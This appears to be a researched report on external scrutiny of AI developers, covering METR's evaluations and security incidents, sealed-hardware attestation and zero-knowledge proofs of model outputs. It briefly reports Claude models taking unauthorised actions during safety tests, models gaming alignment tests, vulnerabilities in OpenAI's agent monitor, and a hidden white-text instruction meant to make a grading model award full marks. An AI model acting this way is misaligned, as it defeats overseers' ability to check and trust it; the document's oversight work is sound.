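Between late June and early November 2026, METR published evaluations of two new models before their release, the OpenAI investigation, a stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, two reviews of Anthropic's Risk Report and the assessment that accompanied the second. Its president also gave written testimony to the US Senate. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it also planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models had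 taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during safety tests.

Small teams can still find serious problems. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on the stress test at OpenAI, and METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities. A single METR employee had found several at Anthropic in a similar exercise earlier in the year. Relying so heavily on one organisation is a greater worry. If METR's staff share a blind spot, they may miss the same problem at every developer they visit, and readers may mistake several reassuring reports for independent confirmation.

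Money is likely to attract more evaluators. Besides METR and Accenture, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Expertise may take longer to build. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. To maintain quality as the field grows, Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body could withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work.

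AI agents can also do more of the reading, as they did at OpenAI. This speeds up a small team, but someone still has to check the agents' work, which the investigators there had little time to do.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

METR could investigate at OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed. If the company had not invited the investigators back, they would have had to work from incomplete data and might never have corrected their mistake about the agent's name. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it.

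Developers also have reasons to continue the arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might escape human control. backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's own summary, explains that each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Once four leading developers have accepted terms like these, a fifth that refuses will look as if it has something to hide. This is the kind of unravelling Grossman described, and it works better here than in New York because everyone knows which companies build the most capable models.

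Concern for reputation probably does more to stop a company from removing evaluators than to stop it from gradually reducing their access. Anthropic publicly announced that six evaluators had moved in, so removing them would be embarrassing. Slower answers from staff or a narrower scope for the next project would attract much less attention. Evaluators can guard against this gradual loss by securing and using the right to describe their access in every report, as METR's November assessment does for redactions.

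### No settled methods

Even an independent evaluator with permanent access needs a reliable way to measure risk, and Cotra argues that nobody has one for the risk of humans losing control of AI. Scores on alignment tests aren't conclusive, since models may have learned in training to game them. Companies' public claims about safety are also too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore thinks that talk of auditing is premature, and wants outsiders to work more like scientists by proposing hypotheses about a risk, looking for evidence in many ways and publishing as much of it as they can.

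Publishing the evidence would also help readers judge the evaluators. If evaluators published only a verdict, readers could not easily tell careful work from careless work, and a developer could get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra adds that competitors learn about each other's safety work mostly through public reports, which are rarely detailed enough for them to copy what works.

Cotra's objection is convincing for a claim such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", but many useful claims are narrower. For example, a developer might say that a safeguard runs on all of its traffic, and an auditor could check this today without a theory of AI risk. Such checks are worth doing. rud.is reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the coverage of a classifier (a program that screens for dangerous content). A simple automated check might have caught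 the gap within days if someone had set one up.

Auditing and open-ended investigation therefore suit different claims, and Brundage and colleagues leave room for both. They want auditors to follow a standard process but choose their own methods and measures, and change the scope when they find something unexpected. The people running these projects are still working out the practical rules. When Anthropic announced the partnership with Accenture, it said there were no standards yet for what evaluators inside a company should be able to see or how they should report what they find. METR had published a proposal in July that set out which questions outside investigations of AI misbehaviour should answer, what access they might need and how to share the findings.

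### Evaluators as targets for theft

Each outsider who receives a developer's secrets gives thieves another person they could steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server when a software flaw left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker stole a key that gave access to AI models and over three weeks used about $600,000 worth of free credits that the developer had given METR.

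METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and, since nobody was paying for the credits, spending had no natural limit. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive information.

The second incident could have been more serious. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to the most advanced models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. At the time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases and had mistakenly stored some sensitive data from AI models there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it, and believes they obtained no sensitive information in either incident. While it investigated, METR turned off nearly all of its public services and cut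 off its staff's access to sensitive data.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring. It already had the kinds of controls that developers expect. For example, METR (2026) explained in February that its researchers could see transcripts only from models they had permission to work on. Such restrictions limit the damage from a theft, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check a researcher's conclusions.

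Having evaluators work on the developer's premises and equipment, as the six at Anthropic do, should keep more of the developer's secrets inside the company. But it may also let the developer see which files the evaluators open and which questions they are pursuing, which would help a company that wanted to hide something from them.

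## Safety tests run inside sealed hardware

Giving evaluators on-site access exposes a developer's secrets to more people. A developer may want an outside test but refuse to hand over its model's weights. The auditor may refuse to hand over its test questions, or even to send them to the developer's servers, in case the developer trains the model on them. One solution is to run the test on a computer that neither side can see into.

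### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory and stops all other software on the machine, including the owner's management software, from reading or changing it. Early TEEs protected one small program. Newer ones from Intel, AMD and Amazon can hold a virtual machine, which is a complete computer simulated in software, so they have room for a language model.

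Remote attestation lets an outsider check whether a reply from a distant server came from a TEE and what program the TEE was running. As the TEE starts, the processor hashes the code being loaded, and this hash is called the measurement. The processor puts the measurement in a short report, which it signs with a private key designed never to leave the chip.

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists three checks for the outsider to make:

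1. The signature is valid under the chip maker's certificates, so the report came from a genuine chip.
2. The measurement matches a reference value that the outsider trusts, so the chip loaded the expected program.
3. The report contains a random number that the outsider has just sent, so nobody is replaying an old report.

How much the second check shows depends on where the reference value comes from. If the company publishes the program's source code, and everyone who compiles it gets an identical file, outsiders can calculate the measurement themselves and read the code to see what the program does. Otherwise, a match shows only that the TEE is running whatever program the company approved.

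The report can also include a public key that the program in the TEE has just generated. Only that program can decrypt data encrypted with the key, so the outsider can send it a secret that the machine's owner cannot read.

### An audit that neither side can read

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses these tools to run safety benchmarks. The auditor and a regulator first agree on the test program and questions. Three steps follow, called prepare, audit and inference.

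The optional prepare step exists because TEEs are often too small for the full model. The developer encrypts its model and sends it to a TEE, which makes a compressed version by storing each weight less precisely. The TEE hashes both versions, returns the compressed one, and publishes an attestation that it came from the original. The attestation goes into a transparency log, a public list designed so that nobody can remove or change an entry without being detected.

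For the audit, a fresh TEE starts up, and the developer and the auditor each check its attestation. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted questions and test program. The test runs in a further partition inside the TEE, so neither side's code can tamper with the rest, and it produces a single combined score. The TEE signs a statement that ties the score to the digests of the model, questions and test program, publishes the statement in the log, and shuts down. The inference step comes later, when customers use the model.

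The sealed hardware keeps the developer's weights secret from the auditor and the auditor's questions secret from the developer, so an auditor could reuse the questions. Everyone has to trust the maker of the hardware. In principle, neither side has to trust the company that hosts the machine, but in the prototype Amazon Web Services (AWS) both made the hardware and hosted the machine. The public also has to trust the auditor and the regulator, because nobody else can read the questions.

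A developer might try rerunning the test until it got a good score. Each new TEE generates new keys, so the auditor has to upload the questions again for every run and can count the runs. That count matters because the machine's operator could cut its connection before a bad score reached the log. Schnabl and colleagues do not analyze attacks that only block the service.

### What the prototype cost

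The prototype ran on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE which has no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs language models. Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, compressed to four bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (real users' messages, some of them attempts to provoke a toxic reply), the only one of the three that tests safety in the usual sense.

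The experiment compared a trusted execution environment (TEE) with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

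By these figures, the TEE cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. The paper's introduction gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Sealing the computation slowed it by only about 10%, but it also required a larger machine, and together these roughly doubled the price again.

Processing a million tokens would cost $58, which is little for an audit, but it would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. That speed is tolerable for a short list of questions but not for an audit like Petri's, where several models hold hundreds of long conversations. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a TEE with a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five, but they haven't built one.

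Safety results for a compressed model may not hold for the full one. The compressed model in the TEE scored 7.5 percentage points lower on MMLU than the full model on the GPU, although their rates of toxic replies differed by only one reply in 500. The attestation from the prepare step proves only that the compressed model came from the full one, so if a developer tests the compressed model and sells the full one, someone still has to show that the two behave alike.

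### Confirming which model is answering

A customer who sees a good score in the log needs to know that the model they are using is the one that was tested. They can't check this by hashing the weights, because the developer keeps them private.

In the inference step, a TEE downloads the audit's entry from the log and includes it in its own attestation, which the customer can check. When the developer loads a model, the TEE hashes it and shuts down if the hash differs from the one in the log. The customer then sends an encrypted prompt and receives the reply with a signed statement that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply.

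This also catches honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version. A customer who received a dangerous answer could use the signed statements to show a regulator that an audited model had produced it, which would be evidence against the audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use the method in court after an accident to prove that the car's model had passed its audit.

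The guarantee covers only answers that come from a TEE. If the developer tests a model in sealed hardware and then serves it from ordinary servers, customers can see the tested model's scores in the log but cannot confirm that they are using that model.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." The paper's example is a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications and keeps its scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor proposals to the model. Attestation could show an applicant that the declared model and rules had processed the unaltered proposal. But an applicant might hide an instruction to award full marks in white text on a white page, and the TEE would still sign the inflated score. Bicakci's design therefore screens proposals for hidden text and records what it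 finds. Signing the results of a safety benchmark likewise doesn't make a weak test any better.

A matching measurement in attestation shows that the program is the expected one, but that program may still have bugs. If a bug lets someone change the score, the chip will sign the changed score.

The chip maker is another point of failure, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could produce convincing reports of tests that never ran. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips and letting readers choose which attestation to trust. This can make reports harder to forge, but it makes the weights and test questions easier to steal. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three kinds of chip. The chance of fooling a reader who insists on all three attestations is 1 in 8,000, because the attacker must break all three. But each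 chip holds the weights and questions, so the attacker can steal them by breaking any one, which has a probability of about 14%.

### Attacks on the chips

Researchers published several attacks on TEEs in 2025 and 2026, and who could use each one depends on the access it requires. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, requires equipment costing less than $1,000 and physical access to the machine. The attack works against recent Intel and AMD processors and undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs.

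Intel and AMD both replied that their products aren't meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on two earlier physical attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that AMD does not plan to provide a fix. AMD did release protections against another physical attack, described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considers that attack out of scope too.

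The Fabricked attack, made public in April 2026, requires no physical access. According to Tom's Hardware, a malicious cloud host could use it to read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) says the attacker needs administrative privileges on the machine. AMD took responsibility for fixing the flaw and had released most of the updates before announcing it. The attestation report shows whether a machine has the update, so an outsider can check the version and refuse to trust machines without it.

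Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents a computer from a large cloud company and trusts the company to guard the building. The exclusion is a more serious gap when the TEE is supposed to provide evidence about a developer, because the developer may own the building where the computer is kept. The audit machine should therefore be kept on premises that neither the developer nor the auditor controls, and outsiders should check that the attestation came from that specific machine.

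### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The largest uses of this technology so far protect users' privacy. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. A user's device sends a request only to servers that attest to running software Apple has approved. Apple publishes that software so outsiders can look for anything that would break its privacy promises.

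Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the resources available to researchers: the compiled software for each release, a log they can check for consistency, source code for certain key components, and tools for running a release on their own Mac. Apple gave third-party auditors and selected researchers early access, then opened these resources to everyone. It offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws and up to $100,000 for a way to run software that the attestation doesn't cover. These rewards give outside researchers a reason to check the system, and Apple pays only if they find a problem.

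In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it neither makes the chips nor controls the building. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions that would also suit safety audits. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers, so forging one maker's signatures would not be enough. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder to add a tampered one unnoticed. Apple said it would phase in all the protections during a summer preview.

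All this is evidence about which software handles a request and what happens to the data. It doesn't show whether the model's answers are accurate or safe, and Apple doesn't claim that it does.

### The faults reviewers found in Meta's system

Meta faced a similar problem with WhatsApp, whose encryption prevents Meta from reading messages. In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing, designed to let people use an AI model to summarise unread messages or suggest wording while keeping the text hidden even from Meta (Meta, 2025). The system uses TEEs built on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Before launch, Meta hired two security firms, Trail of Bits and NCC Group, to look for flaws.

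Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues found in 12 weeks of work, eight of them rated high in severity. Several of the worst concerned the attestation. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some settings after the processor had taken its measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run harmful code inside the TEE, and the attestation would still have been valid.

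The attestation reports also lacked a fresh random number, the third check on Bicakci's list. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have kept its report and reused it indefinitely to pass off a fake server as a real one. There were two other high-severity issues: the system did not verify the GPUs' attestation, and outsiders could not rebuild the software to confirm what the measurement stood for.

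A user's phone would have accepted all of this because the signatures were valid. People found the faults by asking what the signatures did not cover. Trail of Bits adds that Meta would have found many of the issues if it had tested the system with malicious inputs, so software could have caught them once someone thought to write the tests.

*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports NCC Group's review, which took 115 person-days and produced 21 findings. Both firms noticed that WhatsApp relied on the TEE to report which security updates it had, instead of checking AMD's signed certificate, so a compromised machine could have reported updates it didn't have.

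| | Trail of Bits | NCC Group |
|---|---|---|
| Issues found | 28 | 21 |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | 4 | 0 |
| Left as they were | 8 | 5 |

Meta explained why it did not fix each of the remaining issues, all of which both firms rated low-severity or informational. Trail of Bits says Meta has made progress on letting outsiders rebuild the software but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

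Bakos Lang and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to take some things on trust. AMD's and NVIDIA's technologies have "imperfect track records", and some of Meta's code is not public. The design also depends on two outside companies. Fastly passes on requests so that Meta can't tell who sent them, and Cloudflare keeps the transparency log. Both have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the main deterrent to helping Meta cheat is the damage to their reputations if someone found out.

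Meta paid both firms but let them publish embarrassing findings, which counts in favour of the reviews. The reviews covered the code as it stood in 2025, and NCC Group warns that the version at launch might differ. Together they probably took more labour than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, but software can reuse their result, because every phone can automatically check that it is talking to the reviewed program. Each time Meta changes the program, though, someone has to decide whether it needs another review.

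### What cloud companies offer

A developer that wants to give customers this kind of evidence could rent most of the hardware today. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed 20 ways of overseeing AI models in use, based on vendors' documents from May 2026. Google Cloud and AWS rent out trusted execution environments (TEEs), but Vertex AI and Bedrock, their services for accessing AI models, did not let customers confirm that a model was running in one. Anthropic and OpenAI did not document a service that let customers do this.

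Ansari left out Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service because it largely duplicates OpenAI's own. Bicakci reports that Microsoft runs a language model in a TEE with a public attestation policy, and that Anthropic has published a technical approach to something similar. Publishing an approach does not mean that customers can buy a product based on it.

According to Ansari, product decisions are holding this back more than missing technology. The survey rates attested use of a model as "near-term" (roughly two to three years away), while cryptographic proofs that need no trusted chip require considerably more research. According to the survey, none of the 20 methods is adequate against a model's operator with the resources of a state.

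Apple and Meta had a commercial reason to build their systems, because they wanted people to send them private data and expected those people to distrust them. Companies that sell access to models face less commercial pressure, since most customers already accept that the provider can see their prompts, and few ask for proof of which model answered. Ansari thinks a regulator could require attestation within the same two to three years, because providers would only have to adapt existing equipment.

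## Cryptographic proofs about a model and its outputs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that its model gave a stated output without asking others to trust a special chip, as an attestation from sealed hardware does. The developer runs the model on any suitable computer and produces a file that others can check using cryptography alone. For years, this took far too long to be practical for large language models. In November 2026, two teams published systems that can do it with roughly 40 to 90 times the compute needed to run the model.

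### A proof about one loan decision

Suppose a bank's lending model contains three secret numbers: a weight of 3 for income, a weight of 2 for years in work, and a pass mark of 20. An applicant enters an income of 4 (in tens of thousands) and 5 years in work. The model computes 3 × 4 + 2 × 5 = 22, which is above the pass mark, and approves the loan. The bank can prove that it applied its model correctly in four steps:

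1. Before any applications arrive, the bank publishes a commitment to the three secret numbers.
2. It rewrites the model as equations that use only addition and multiplication. Engineers call this set of equations an arithmetic circuit.
3. It fills in the equations with the secret numbers and uses the result to generate a proof.
4. The applicant gives a verifier program the proof, the commitment, the inputs and the decision, and the program accepts or rejects the proof.

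The weighted sum is easy to write as an equation, but the comparison with the pass mark is harder. The bank has to show that the margin, 22 − 20 = 2, isn't negative. It writes the margin in binary digits, as b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄, and adds the equation b(b − 1) = 0 for each digit, which holds only if the digit is 0 or 1. For a margin of 2, b₁ is 1 and the other digits are 0. A score of 17 would give a margin of −3, which no choice of digits can produce.

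| Public | Hidden | What the bank proves |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs 4 and 5, the decision, the commitment and the form of the equations | The weights 3 and 2, the pass mark 20, the score 22 and the margin 2 | It knows numbers that match the commitment and lead from these inputs to this decision |

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form as C(x, w) = y, where C is the circuit, x the public input, w the secret and y the public output. The proof reveals nothing further about w, but the outputs might. An outsider who saw enough approvals and refusals could estimate the bank's weights.

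### Why checking is cheap and proving is expensive

The verifier checks the calculation without repeating it. The prover encodes all the intermediate values in polynomials, chosen so that the whole calculation is correct only if certain polynomial equations hold. The prover commits to the polynomials, and the verifier then tests the equations at a few random points.

A few points are enough because two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If the degree is one million and the verifier picks a random point from 2⁶⁴ possibilities, a false equation will pass with probability at most about 1 in 18 trillion. The prover can't tailor the polynomials to the point because it has already committed to them. In practice, software usually derives the point by hashing the prover's commitments, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the prover.

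The prover has to do much more work. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion values that the prover must commit to when a model with 32 billion parameters processes 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words). Computer Architecture Today, a blog about chip design, attributes the prover's workload partly to heavy arithmetic, such as hashing, and partly to moving and rearranging large amounts of data.

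### Rounding and other awkward steps

Language models do more than add and multiply. *NanoZK* (2026) lists several operations that are hard to convert into circuits, including softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Proof systems usually handle these with a lookup table of inputs and their correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. Such steps can easily take more work than the simple arithmetic. In the loan example, the weighted sum takes two multiplications, while the five binary digits in the comparison take five.

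Rounding is harder to deal with, because a proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer. Computers normally run models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the answer. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Solberg points out that a server's results can vary with the number of requests it processes together, and that a single changed token alters every later one.

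Most proof systems therefore replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. The proof's arithmetic starts again from zero when a total reaches a certain prime number. If the prime were 97, the system would treat 100 and 3 as equal, and a cheat could substitute one for the other. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and the system also proves limits on the size of the numbers so that no total can wrap around unnoticed.

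The whole-number version performs slightly worse than the original model. Solberg's version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, ranked the same next token first as the original did at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It scored 81.8% on the academic test MMLU, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on a set of school maths problems, compared with 88.6%. Two common ways of compressing the model lowered its MMLU score by at most 0.2 points. A provider might accept a difference this small, but a safety test of the original model doesn't automatically apply to the whole-number version.

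### Audits that reveal neither data nor model

Some of the earliest proposals for using cryptographic proofs with language models and other large systems were about auditing. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers attach proofs to their benchmark results, because customers otherwise have to trust them. The developer would keep its weights private and prove that the model it had committed to produced the published score.

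*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) describes ZkAudit, which also covers training. The developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the model, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it calculated the answer correctly.

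Scaramuzza and colleagues list three kinds of audit that ZkAudit can perform. A copyright audit could establish whether the training data included a particular work, a censorship audit could look for content that a platform had suppressed, and a counterfactual audit could examine how the outcome would have differed under other conditions. ZkAudit worked on MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, and on a recommendation model, which chooses what to show users. Both are much smaller than a modern chatbot. Training repeats a model's calculations many times, so proving how a model was trained is harder than proving how it produced a single answer.

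Someone also has to turn each question into a formula. A program can check for exact copies of a photograph, but it can't decide whether a developer's use of the photograph was lawful.

Scaramuzza and colleagues designed ZKMLOps to make such audits routine. An engineer and a software architect first record the audit's purpose, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the item to examine and the type of proof. The software then runs the proof and keeps track of the files. In their example, a financial company has to satisfy a regulator. ZKMLOps gives the auditor evidence about a well-defined calculation, but the auditor still decides whether the company has complied with the law.

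The researchers also compared full proofs with sealed hardware and with sampling, in which the provider records every request but produces proofs for only a random selection.

| Method | What an outsider relies on | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof | Cryptography | Every calculation in the proof | High for each request |
| Sealed hardware | The chip and its maker | Whatever runs inside the sealed part | Low |
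| Proofs of a random sample | Cryptography and the odds of selection | Selected requests directly, the rest statistically | Rises with the share selected |

Researchers concluded that full proofs are the right tool when an auditor asks for evidence on demand. An auditor who asks a few questions a year can wait for a slow proof, but a service that answers millions of people cannot prove every reply. However, the researchers measured costs on small models, and proofs have since become much faster.

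### How fast proofs have become

Early proof systems for language models were slow. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, a system published that year, took roughly 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters and an input of 2,048 tokens, while the model needed less than a tenth of a second per token. *TopLoc* (2025) applied zkLLM's published figures to every new token in a reply and estimated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove.

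Even in 2026, several papers dismissed cryptographic proofs as impractical, including two whose claims are now out of date. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* stated in February that proofs were thousands of times slower than ordinary use and infeasible for large models. In April, Bicakci called them "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters.

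Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, gives figures for the older systems, which make the change easier to see.

| System | Model | Proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million parameters | 3,652 seconds | 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds | Ordinary processors |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
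| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 220 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One H100 GPU |

These times aren't directly comparable because the systems prove different things on different hardware. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, but part of that difference comes from Sable's newer GPU. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for any one token, so FlashProve has less computation to prove than the model's size suggests.

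Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an output as to compute it, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. This is about $16 per million tokens, compared with $58 for the sealed-hardware prototype that Schnabl and colleagues ran on a much smaller model. But that prototype had no GPU, and Song cites measurements in which sealing an H100 GPU reduced its throughput by only 3% to 15%. Sealed hardware is therefore still far cheaper if an outsider is willing to trust the chip.

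Some claims about proving speed are hard to check. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes the launch of a start-up, Attestable, which reported proving 53 tokens per second for a model with 31 billion parameters. As of 12 August, the company had not said which proof system it used or released anything that would let outsiders rerun the benchmark. By contrast, the code for both FlashProve and Sable is public.

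### What FlashProve proves

FlashProve is a prototype from Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a customer can't currently rule out, for example, that a routing service has quietly substituted a cheaper model or that an attacker has altered the reply on its way. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help verify compliance with rules that limit the pace of AI development.

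Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports what this takes in practice:

- The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the model's weights, once for roughly 16 million requests.
- One H100 GPU then proves about 110 tokens per second.
- The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 18.8 MB for each request of 1,024 tokens.
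- Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one.

Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model with standard software, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load the team tested. Anyone with an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory can run the prover, since the code is free and the tests used Meta's open model, not one of Anthropic's. A customer can check a proof without a GPU and without seeing the weights, but needs a provider willing to generate it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes a description of the work as "intermediate progress".

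The team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. It also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast verifier used in practice on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug in the prover shouldn't make a sound verifier accept a false statement, but it could leak the weights that the proof is supposed to hide.

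According to Solberg, FlashProve's default proof establishes only that one token is the model's first choice after a given stretch of text, so a single proof can't rule out tampering earlier in the reply. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, which many services use to vary their answers. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof will still verify for the shorter reply. Solberg has a competing system to promote, but these limits are specific enough for others to confirm in the published code.

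A one-token check can still expose a provider that regularly substitutes a cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model picks the same next token 80% of the time. One check misses the substitution 80% of the time, but 20 independent checks all miss it only about 1% of the time. One-token checks won't reliably detect a single altered reply.

Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including where it stops and any random choices, which must follow from a seed that the provider didn't pick. But the proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits open models, whose weights are already public. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 MB, which an auditor could manage but few customers would want with every answer.

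### Proving the model that customers really use

FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a whole-number model. A provider that serves the ordinary floating-point version will sometimes give an honest answer that it can't prove. Solberg reports that the top-ranked token in FlashProve's version differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A customer who treated every failed proof as fraud would accuse honest providers.

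The provider could serve the whole-number version to everyone. Solberg's software for this generated tokens slightly faster than a common compressed version of the model when handling one request at a time. With 32 requests at a time, it ran at 79% of that version's speed. It also read long prompts more slowly. A large provider would have to rebuild much of its serving software to produce evidence that few customers currently ask for.

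In Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, the provider serves its normal model and records the calculation as it goes. It then commits to the record and proves randomly chosen pieces of it, each of which must be correct to within an allowed rounding error. Song checked about 1.85 million pieces of honest computation from five models and found none that the method would have wrongly rejected.

Because only some pieces of the calculation are checked, a provider could do just under half of the work incorrectly at Song's default setting and still pass. Song argues that this setting is enough to catch the usual ways of saving money, since a provider that switches to a cheaper model changes nearly all of the calculation. Lowering the limit on incorrect work from a half to a tenth raises the number of pieces to prove from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

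Those numbers are high because a dishonest provider can retry. The software chooses the pieces by hashing the provider's own commitments, so the provider could keep changing an irrelevant detail until the software chose only correct pieces. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the work is wrong, the probability that 105 random pieces are all correct is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. Over 2⁶⁴ attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 1 in 2⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion. The 315 pieces consist of three groups of 105, which cover different parts of the work.

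FlashProve-Next is less mature than its rivals. Song's most complete test used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and proving a reply took about 103 times as long as generating it. Proving 1% of replies would therefore roughly double the amount of computing a provider does.

Proving a small share of replies can deter systematic fraud if the provider commits to every reply before learning which ones it must prove. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and each proof reliably detects the substitution, 100 randomly chosen replies have about a 99.4% chance of including at least one substituted reply (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If it substitutes the model for one request in 1,000, the chance is under 10%. Sampling therefore protects customers from routinely getting a worse model than they paid for, but does little for someone worried about a single dangerous reply.

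### What the committed numbers stand for

The equations in a proof about the bank's loan decision only connect the inputs and the weights to the decision. The proof would still verify if the weights discriminated against some applicants, or if the applicant had lied about income.

Training data raises the same difficulty. A developer that wanted to pass a copyright audit might commit to a data set with the disputed books removed. ZkAudit makes this harder, because the developer must also prove that the committed data produced the committed weights. But the developer could train a second model on the clean data, let the auditor examine that one, and serve customers the original. Customers could catch the switch only if live replies came with proofs that the audited model produced them. The developer could also keep the books in the data but reword them, and a check for exact copies would miss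 them.

Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, from a 2026 paper by Gong, Liu and Li, which exploits proofs that publish a model's architecture but hide its weights. A provider can build a model with the advertised number of parameters but fill it with zeros or simple patterns, which makes most of the calculation trivial. The customer then pays for a large model and gets the equivalent of a small one, even though the proof correctly shows that the output came from the committed weights.

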